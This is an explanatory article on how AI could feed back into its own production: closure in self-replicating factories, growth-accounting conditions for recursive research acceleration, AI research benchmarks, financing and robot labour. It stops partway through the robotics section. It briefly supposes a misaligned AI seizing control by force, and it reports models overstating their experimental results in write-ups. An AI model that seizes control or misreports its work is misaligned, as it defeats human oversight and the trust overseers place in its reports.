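# How AI production could feed back into its own expansion, and what that means for takeoff

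## What it means for a product to expand its own production

A product feeds back into its own expansion when people can use it to make more of it. Artificial intelligence may do this more than any earlier product has, because AI systems do work, and work goes into making everything else, including the chips they run on, the power stations that supply the chips, and the mines and factories behind both. Forecasters study this feedback because it affects how fast the world would change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.

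Most products can't keep expanding their own production. The owner of a bolt factory can, for a while, grow the business by spending the proceeds from bolts on steel, electricity and more bolt-making machines. But the world needs only so many bolts, and eventually the price falls too low for another machine to pay for itself. The owner also needs people to run the plant, and bolts can't do that work. Demand for even very important products saturates. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of electric lights, which changed daily life without setting off a loop in which people bought ever more of them.

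Now suppose that a company sells general labour: a system that can do nearly any job, with a robot body where the job needs one. Its market is everything that employers now spend on wages. World output had passed $100 trillion a year by 2015 (in 2011 dollars), and if roughly 65 per cent of that pays for labour, the market is some $65 trillion a year, not counting new uses. The company can also use its product to dig ore, wire substations, build chip plants and assemble more robots. Much depends on the labour being general enough to include physical work. Without robots, 80,000 Hours expect demand for AI to saturate too, perhaps when everybody already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision and one more chip earns less than it costs.

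The idea that machines could produce more machines predates modern AI. After working on early computers in the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to show how a machine could build a copy of itself. He also produced a theory of how fast an economy can grow by reinvesting its output. In 1965 another mathematician, I. J. Good, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a physical version. He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then operate the entire supply chain, from refining minerals to driving trucks, and build more robots, chip plants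 and data centres. Altman did not estimate how long one round of this would take.

### Closure

Von Neumann's simplest design was a machine with an arm in a "sea" of spare parts. Following a memory tape, it would pick up parts one at a time, throw back the wrong ones, and join the right ones to the copy it was building. Finally, it would copy the tape into the new machine and switch that machine on. The logic works, but the design assumes that the parts already exist. If a machine only assembles ready-made motors and processors, whoever made those parts does most of the work of reproduction.

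Closure is the share of the inputs needed for expansion that a production system can make for itself. The best-known engineering study of closure came out of a summer workshop that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting design for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself.

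The factory starts as a 100-ton "seed", very roughly the load that four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Five paving robots melt the soil into a platform of basalt slabs. Mining robots strip the ground around it, and the factory, under a canopy of solar cells, turns the soil into metals and chemicals, makes parts from them and assembles the parts into machines. After a year of unpacking, the seed is meant to produce its own weight in machinery every working year. The team assumed that rate and then looked for a design to match it, and described its numbers as crude estimates.

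Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which looked at plants that did not have to reproduce, estimated closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which would have to be imported from Earth, "vitamin parts". These were typically light, hard to make and cheap enough to ship, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team also worked out what it would cost to close the gap in raw materials. For each element *n* they defined an extraction ratio,

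R*ₙ* = O*ₙ* / (E*ₙ* × I*ₙ*),

where O*ₙ* is the element's share of the finished machinery, I*ₙ* its share of the lunar soil and E*ₙ* the efficiency of extraction, which they set at 0.93 throughout. The ratio gives the kilograms of soil that the robots must dig to get enough of that element for one kilogram of factory. The scarcest element sets the figure for the whole, since the same soil yields the others along the way. A factory that used only 18 elements would reach full closure at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. One that used the 84 elements in American industry's material consumption of the 1970s would need 2,984. Yet each design passed 90 per cent closure at a ratio of between 2 and 14. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported the same calculation, concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might well be cheaper than making it.

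These percentages measure mass, which overstates how self-sufficient an AI economy would be. A lunar mine can ship in the few microchips it needs, but an economy that runs on AI needs enormous numbers of them. A system that made 95 per cent of its own mass but no chips could not expand its supply of labour.

Parts pose a further difficulty, because a machine for making ball bearings has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. If each part adds, on average, one or more new parts to the list, the list never ends. If the average is below one, the list is finite. At 0.9, for example, the final list is ten times as long as the original, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on sums to ten. The NASA team thought it clear that the list is finite for industry on Earth, which already makes all its own machines, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

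The team distinguished closure in matter, energy and information. For AI a slightly different division is more useful:

- Closure in **labour** means that machines do all the operating, hauling, building and repairing.
- Closure in **energy** means that the system builds and supplies enough power plants to run itself.
- Closure in **materials** means that it mines and refines everything it consists of.
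- Closure in **know-how** means that it has the knowledge to run every step, including knowledge that nobody has written down.

A system can have some of these without the others. The NASA team pointed out that operators on Earth could run the lunar factory by remote control, in which case it would reproduce its hardware but still depend on people to direct it. People could also live in the factory and help it reproduce.

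In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed full closure as a milestone for the field, meaning an AI population that could survive and keep growing without any humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a later debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. Cotra would like somebody to map the production chain and count the people involved.

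Lee's doubts are largely about labour and know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know settings and fixes that no manual contains. Lee also expects robots to do 99 per cent of many jobs but still need a person nearby for the rest, so the mine in Chile would still need someone there. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on the specialists' knowledge, and that a sufficiently general system could relearn the rest by trial and error. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within twenty.

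### Why labour is the critical input

Human industry as a whole already has closure in nearly everything except people. Steelworks, power stations and toolmakers supply one another, and their owners can order more of each. They cannot order more workers. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters:

output = capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

Capital here means machines, buildings and equipment. The exponents are elasticities, so one per cent more capital raises output by about 0.35 per cent, and one per cent more labour raises it by about 0.65 per cent.

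If labour stays fixed and capital grows tenfold, output rises by a factor of only 10^0.35, or about 2.2, because the same machinists have ten times as many lathes to run. Another tenfold increase in capital brings the total gain to a factor of 5. Getting ten times the output from capital alone would take about 720 times as much capital. After the first tenfold increase, each unit of capital yields less than a quarter of what it did before, so reinvesting the same share of output increases capital by a much smaller percentage, and eventually does little more than replace what wears out.

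If owners can build labour as well, they can multiply both inputs by ten, and output grows by a factor of 10^0.35 × 10^0.65 = 10. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Each unit of capital yields as much as before, so reinvesting the same share of output produces the same percentage growth in every round.

Labour by itself would not be enough either. In the formula, ten times the labour with fixed capital gives only about 4.5 times the output. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how AI might affect growth, uses a stricter model in which even unlimited cognitive labour multiplies output only about fourfold if equipment and technology are held constant, because cognitive labour cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials for a house. Labour is critical because it is the one major input that today's industry cannot manufacture. Once industry can manufacture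 labour, all the major inputs can grow together.

The formula leaves out land and ore, and the calculation treats a robot as a full replacement for a worker. Most of the disagreement is about the second assumption. 80,000 Hours thinks most arguments against explosive growth are arguments that sufficiently autonomous robot workers won't exist, not arguments about what would happen if they did.

### Fading, exponential and accelerating growth

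A feedback loop can operate without making growth accelerate. The clearest measure of its effect is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g* per year, the doubling time is 0.693/*g* years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. In fading growth each doubling takes longer than the last, in exponential growth it takes the same time, and in accelerating growth it takes less.

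*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, predicts whether growth will fade, stay exponential or accelerate from how much output rises when every input to the loop doubles. If output less than doubles, growth fades, as it does when people add machines to a fixed workforce. If output exactly doubles, growth is exponential, as when twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If output more than doubles, as when some of the robots also improve robot design, the next doubling comes sooner. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate keeps rising without anyone adding more inputs from outside the loop.

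Exponential growth can still be very fast, and its speed depends heavily on small details of how a system copies itself. Suppose each lunar factory spends a working year building one copy, so the number of factories doubles every working year. After ten working years, which are twenty calendar years in the NASA team's table, there are 512 factories producing 51,200 tons a year. If each machine instead helps build the next one as soon as it is finished, growth becomes continuous at a rate of 1 per working year. The doubling time drops to 0.693 of a working year, and the same period yields more than 12,000 factories. The team's forecast of about a million tons a year after ten years is based on continuous growth.

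When growth accelerates, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 8 years, the next 4, then 2, then 1 and so on, any number of doublings fits within 16 years. No physical process can keep doubling without limit, so the practical question about any accelerating loop is how far it gets before something stops it.

World output grew at an accelerating rate until the early 20th century. *Takeoff speeds report* puts its doubling time at 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Since then, the doubling time has moved between 15 and 31 years with no steady trend. 80,000 Hours attributes the change to population no longer growing in line with the economy. On that account, more output once led to more workers, and robots would restore that link because output could be used to build more of them.

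### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact grows, because the two can differ. Regulation or safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. They might also hold AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, seized control by force and the impact arrived all at once.

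According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. These labels are hard to apply when people disagree about where takeoff starts and ends. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't depend on either point. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

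Even in a "slow" takeoff, output doubles in four years, which means growing at about 19 per cent a year, some six times the recent rate. The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Four years before the two are equal, AI produces about 1 per cent as much as people do. If human output stays flat, total output then grows by roughly 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent in successive years, and by 100 per cent in the fifth. Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow under the test, even though only two years separate the year of 7 per cent growth from the year in which the economy doubles.

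Davidson also warns that dangerous capabilities could exist long before they appear in economic statistics, so a slow takeoff by Christiano's test does not guarantee a long warning.

Davidson turns the test into a scale by using the ratio of each doubling time to the next. Doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, for example, give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, expects a couple of 3s or 4s during the transition, and puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 per cent. A high ratio can occur without self-sustaining acceleration. If robots took over all the labour in production within a short time, the doubling time could fall from two decades to the time factories need to copy themselves, and then stay there.

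## How AI's research and earnings feed back into AI

Two feedback loops are already running and could speed up AI progress even while people still do all the mining and building. In the first, AI systems help to improve AI software and chip designs. In the second, AI earns money, which its owners spend on more chips, power and staff.

### Better software and better chips

Software here means everything that improves an AI system without adding computing power: the training algorithms, the training data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the methods the system uses while answering. Researchers often measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability takes half as much computation to train. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms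 cut the computation needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

In the software loop, an AI system suggests a change to the training method, writes the code and runs an experiment. If the change helps, the company uses it to train its next model, which then continues the research. The main delay in the loop is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimated takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time.

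*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways the new model can help. Greater efficiency means more research output from the same chips on tasks that AI already does, like adding more researchers of the same quality. Greater capability means that AI can do a larger share of the research tasks. Some growth models assume that enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability, which implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper considers this implausible, and if it is right, running more copies of a mediocre system will not keep the feedback loop going.

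The chip-technology loop depends on research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. If AI did this research, the same number of factories could produce more computing power. The loop has a precedent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

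This loop is slower, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of new chips, which takes many months. If one round took a year, the software loop could complete four rounds in that time. Forethought also expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. AI companies can collect training data from their own researchers, whereas chip specialists often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. A third loop, building more chip factories, takes years per round and does need physical labour.

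### When the research loop accelerates

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors worked out when AI research would produce self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition uses three elasticities:

- *a* is the effect of past progress on new progress. If efficiency is 1 per cent higher, researchers make new improvements *a* per cent faster, with the same staff and the same AI.
- *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on new progress.
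- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities.

Efficiency accelerates if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The first term describes research as it worked before AI could help. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found *a* to be well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. Without help from AI, progress in those industries slows down unless somebody keeps adding researchers. The product *b* × *c* is new, and describes how better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it find still better algorithms.

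Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, and progress fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.9, the total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02, and progress accelerates.

The distance from 1 matters as well. At 0.70, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 19 per cent. At 1.02, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 1.4 per cent, so efficiency would have to double 50 times for the growth rate to double once. Forethought guess that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings, before it reached physical limits. A loop that barely met the condition would therefore look much like ordinary exponential growth until it reached those limits.

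Even with AI doing all the research, progress would fade if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them. I. J. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines must set off an intelligence explosion leaves out this condition.

Forethought apply their doubling test to the case in which AI has taken over all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the loop accelerates if each doubling of cognitive work produces more than one doubling of efficiency. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2 doublings for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is above the threshold, but the range includes both a loop that dies away quickly and one that accelerates strongly, so Forethought put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50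 per cent.

Forethought is more confident about chips. Historically, each doubling of spending and effort on hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Part of that gain came from laboratories and equipment rather than thinking, so AI researchers alone would achieve less. Forethought still gives the chip-technology loop a 65 per cent chance of accelerating by itself, and the two loops together 75 per cent. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow the process.

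Acceleration may also be temporary, since the three elasticities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each process accounts for half of a total cost of 100, and AI makes the first ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55 and efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making that process another thousand times cheaper would still leave the total just above 50. Limits on how far a process can improve have a similar effect. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which some part of the work improves very fast until another part limits further progress.

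A shortage of computing power could also slow the research loop, because researchers need it to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

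We can't tell from past data how serious this problem is. Algorithms may work better at large scale because that is how progress works, or because researchers knew more computing power was coming and designed for it. In the second case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different improvements.

### Is AI research accelerating now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of where the loop stands. They rewrote the condition as three factors that must multiply to more than one:

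return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. The number of staff at leading AI companies and the stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is set to 1.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Models trained with more computing score higher in a fairly regular way. If better algorithms raise scores as much as more computing does, the third factor is about 6.5, meaning that 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score. One extra point therefore takes about 15 per cent more efficiency (1 divided by 6.5). For the loop to sustain itself, that point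 has to bring at least 15 per cent more research.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much each point increases research productivity, so the estimate comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI multiplied their productivity by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. To reach the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to multiply research productivity by about ten.

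On these numbers, AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but they are weak evidence. The fourfold gain is engineers' estimate for their own work, and the authors think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Faster engineering is also not the same as faster research, which needs experiments and good ideas as well as code.

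The threshold could be lower than the 9 per cent the paper calculates. A more recent estimate, which the paper lists but does not use here, counts every stage of development and puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. If research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold rises. That is plausible too, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

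An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is still rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

A more direct approach is to give AI systems research to do and compare them with people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research skill, which is choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. If AI is good at this, it could learn more from the same number of chips, which would ease the shortage of computing for experiments.

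Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. In each run, the AI system under test could only describe experiments. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported back. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding system under the same limits, without AI advice on what to try. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

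The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

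The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' scores, has doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no similar speed-up. This measure ignores how much computing a model used, whereas the multiplier depends on how quickly the model reached a given score. The recent speed-up is therefore in how efficiently models use their experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. If the trend continues and carries over to the work inside AI companies, the model's probability that improving research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both conditions are hard to meet. The test problems were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, and someone had already chosen the questions and written the scoring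 rules.

AI systems have done much worse when they had to come up with the main idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had not seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the best AI attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one technique, and another might have been easier or harder for AI to match.

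*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies that support the same conclusion. AI agents handled all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Anthropic also found a gap between AI and human researchers in judging ideas. In 92 pairwise comparisons of AI safety research proposals, human researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

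These results are consistent with each other if the hard part for models is deciding what to work on and what counts as a good answer. When given a clear number to improve, the best models now choose experiments more efficiently than experts do. The *b* in the earlier condition may already be high for research with a clear metric and low for other research. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in that situation.

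### Narrow and broad capabilities

The skills that improve algorithms may also differ from the skills that most of the economy pays for. The research loop needs only the first kind, so AI could rapidly get better at AI research while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call these two kinds of skill narrow and broad capabilities. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

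They add a term to the condition to cover this. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total still exceeds 1 after including the change in how well efficiency translates into broad capability. If that translation weakens by 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the total of 1.02 from above becomes 1.02 − 0.1 = 0.92 for broad capabilities. AI research then speeds up while progress in other work slows down. This might happen if better algorithms were enough for programming but other jobs also required data that nobody had collected.

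Existing models already show some unevenness. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

The two kinds of capability are partly linked, however. A system that excelled only at improving algorithms might discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples, and broad capabilities would then catch up quickly. If that did not happen, the money loop would be weaker than the research loop, because customers mostly pay for broad capabilities.

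### From revenue to computing power

Suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar. After paying staff and covering the electricity and chips used to serve that customer, the company has 40 cents left. It spends this on new servers that will bring in twice their cost in revenue over their working life. The first dollar therefore leads to another 80 cents of revenue, which leads to 64 cents, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total, including the first dollar, comes to five dollars. If 60 cents had been left, each dollar would have led to $1.20, and the company could have kept expanding out of its own earnings.

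Fast growth makes outside money more important. To triple its revenue in the next round, the same company would need $1.50 worth of servers for each dollar it now earns. It has 40 cents, so investors or lenders would have to provide the other $1.10.

These amounts are illustrative, but leading AI companies are in a similar position. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though growth at some companies differs widely from that rate. They also report that outside investment, not revenue, funds most of the leading companies' spending. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The money loop therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn later. A better model can attract funding for more chips before it has earned much, but investors could lose confidence and cut that funding even while the technology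 was improving. Cunningham and colleagues found no good estimates of how strongly a company's funding responds to the abilities of its models.

When the new servers arrive, the company divides them between serving customers, running experiments and training models. Extra experiments and larger training runs lead to better AI, which can earn more, and this connects the research loop to the money loop. The company can also spend money on training data and researchers. By one estimate, researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing major models.

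Much of the value of AI never reaches this loop because AI companies don't collect it as revenue and so can't spend it on chips. Studies that ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots suggest that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Effects on business have also been small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

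### How the loops combine

Research and revenue can reinforce each other enough to accelerate progress when neither would do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to cover this. Let *y* be the effect of AI capabilities on revenue, *t* the effect of more training computing and data on capabilities, and *e* the effect on new progress of more computing for experiments and for running AI researchers. The condition becomes

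*bc* / (1 − *a*) + *yt* + *cye* / (1 − *a*) > 1.

The first term in the formula represents the research loop alone. The second represents revenue spent on more training, and the third represents revenue spent on more research. The formula is based on the assumption that 1 per cent more revenue leads to 1 per cent faster additions to chips and data.

With the values that gave 0.70 earlier (*a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8), the research term is 0.57. This is below 1, so on its own the research loop still fades. If *y* is 0.5, *t* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, the money terms add 0.40 and 0.11, bringing the total to 1.09, and progress accelerates. If *y* is only 0.3, the total is 0.88 and progress fades. The outcome can therefore depend on how much customers and investors pay for better AI, and little is known about that. Cunningham and colleagues leave the money terms out of their 9 per cent calculation,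 partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, divided into sectors such as software research, hardware research and ordinary production. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive (the technological loop), and higher output pays for more research (the economic loop). Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

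Their column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, suggests that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating about 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other fields. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years.

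No economy can produce infinite output, so the simulation is best read as showing that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The 13 per cent figure also assumes, generously, that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. This is because, in the simplest version of the model, a given percentage increase in output from the automated tasks always has the same percentage effect on total output, however plentiful their output already is. The authors consider such bottlenecks important but find that growth can still explode despite them if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold might show nothing dramatic for many decades.

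This is the main reason their conclusion sounds so different from the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. The 9 per cent figure describes how much AI has recently helped one kind of research, while the 13 per cent threshold describes what a whole economy could do if money, hardware and software all fed into each other and no remaining human task became a bottleneck.

### Paying for automation

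An economy can have technical self-replication without self-financing, and vice versa. Technical self-replication means machines can do all the work of producing more machines. Self-financing means the income from the machines covers the cost of building more.

The technical feedback has large effects if there is money to fund it. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could replicate themselves, would greatly raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough to do this, although it would speed up the change.

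Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the financial side. Investment has to come from somebody's savings, and part of those savings comes from wages. Automation can reduce wages, so if it moves too fast it may shrink one of the sources of money that it depends on. The authors use the term "breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's jobs, are enough to maintain the automated system and keep extending it. Workers' savings are then no longer necessary. In simplified form, breakaway requires that

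savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ the investment needed to continue.

In an economy with an output of 100, 35 might go to the owners of capital, 13 to the owners of artificial labour and 52 to workers. If owners save 40 per cent of their income and continuing automation costs 22, the owners save 0.4 × 48 = 19.2, and workers' savings have to cover the remaining 2.8. If AI then takes over more jobs and its owners' income rises from 13 to 26, the owners save 0.4 × 61 = 24.4. This is more than the 22 needed, so the economy has reached breakaway.

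In this example, total output did not change, but the owners received a larger share of it. Edhan and Hellman show that this effect can be strong enough to support breakaway even when output falls. If output dropped to 95 and the new shares stayed the same, the owners would still save about 23.2, more than the 22 needed to continue. Holding that cost at 22 may be too optimistic, because in their basic model each further step of automation costs more as fewer tasks remain, unless the economy can continue with smaller steps.

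Breakaway is therefore a poor guide to how much work people still do. It could happen while many jobs still need people, and an economy with almost no human work left could still depend on savings from the remaining wages.

An AI company that relies on investors is not financing itself, but if the investors' money comes from the profits of other businesses, it counts as capital income in Edhan and Hellman's model. AI companies could therefore need outside money for years after the economy as a whole had stopped needing workers' savings to expand its machines.

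## How AI could supply physical labour

AI may be able to design and fund a chip factory, but somebody still has to pour the concrete and install and repair the machines. AI can get this work done by directing people or by operating machines such as robots. Directing people takes little new hardware, so it could start sooner, but the gains stop once everyone available is working well. Factories can keep making more robots, so a loop in which labour produces more labour depends on them.

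### AI directing human workers

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe workers who wear phones or other sensors, so that an AI system can follow what they do and advise them as they do it. On a building site, for instance, the system might tell an inexperienced electrician which cable to connect next, and move a crew to other work when a delivery is late. It could also compare thousands of people doing the same job and pass on the fastest method. Forethought estimated that all this could raise physical output about tenfold:

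better workers (2) × better-run firms (3) × more manual workers (2) = 12, or roughly 10.

The factor of 2 for better workers comes mainly from studies of people within the same firm, where the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI direction would therefore have to raise the average worker to the top of that range. This is plausible where the difference is knowledge, such as how to find the fault in a pump, and less plausible where it is strength, stamina or years of practice with a tool. Forethought also points out that American labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay depends on local living costs and how unpleasant the job is as well as on skill. However, AI might find better methods than today's best workers use.

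The factor of 3 for better-run firms is the largest and the hardest to defend. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI could give every firm better planning. But some top firms also have newer machines or a strong brand that lets them charge more, and AI advice would not give every firm these. Top firms may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the 3 by the 2 counts part of the gain twice.

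Doubling the number of manual workers would require as many people to move from office jobs as now do manual work. Even if they did, they would have to share the existing equipment. In the standard formula from the first section, where labour has an exponent of 0.65, doubling the workforce with the same capital multiplies output by only 2^0.65, or about 1.6. A factory that now closes at night could increase its output by more than this by adding a second shift.

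If better workers also count as extra labour using the same equipment, the total gain is 4^0.65 × 3, or about 7.4. With more cautious factors of 1.5 for better workers, 2 for firms and 1.5 for the number of workers, the gain is about 3.4. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 37 years to triple, so either gain would be huge. But it would happen only once, because the number of people still sets a limit.

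### From remote work to robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that robots would follow once AI could do the cognitive work people do. Binder reasons that an AI system able to do every job people already do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation, would need spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. With those skills, it could also operate machinery.

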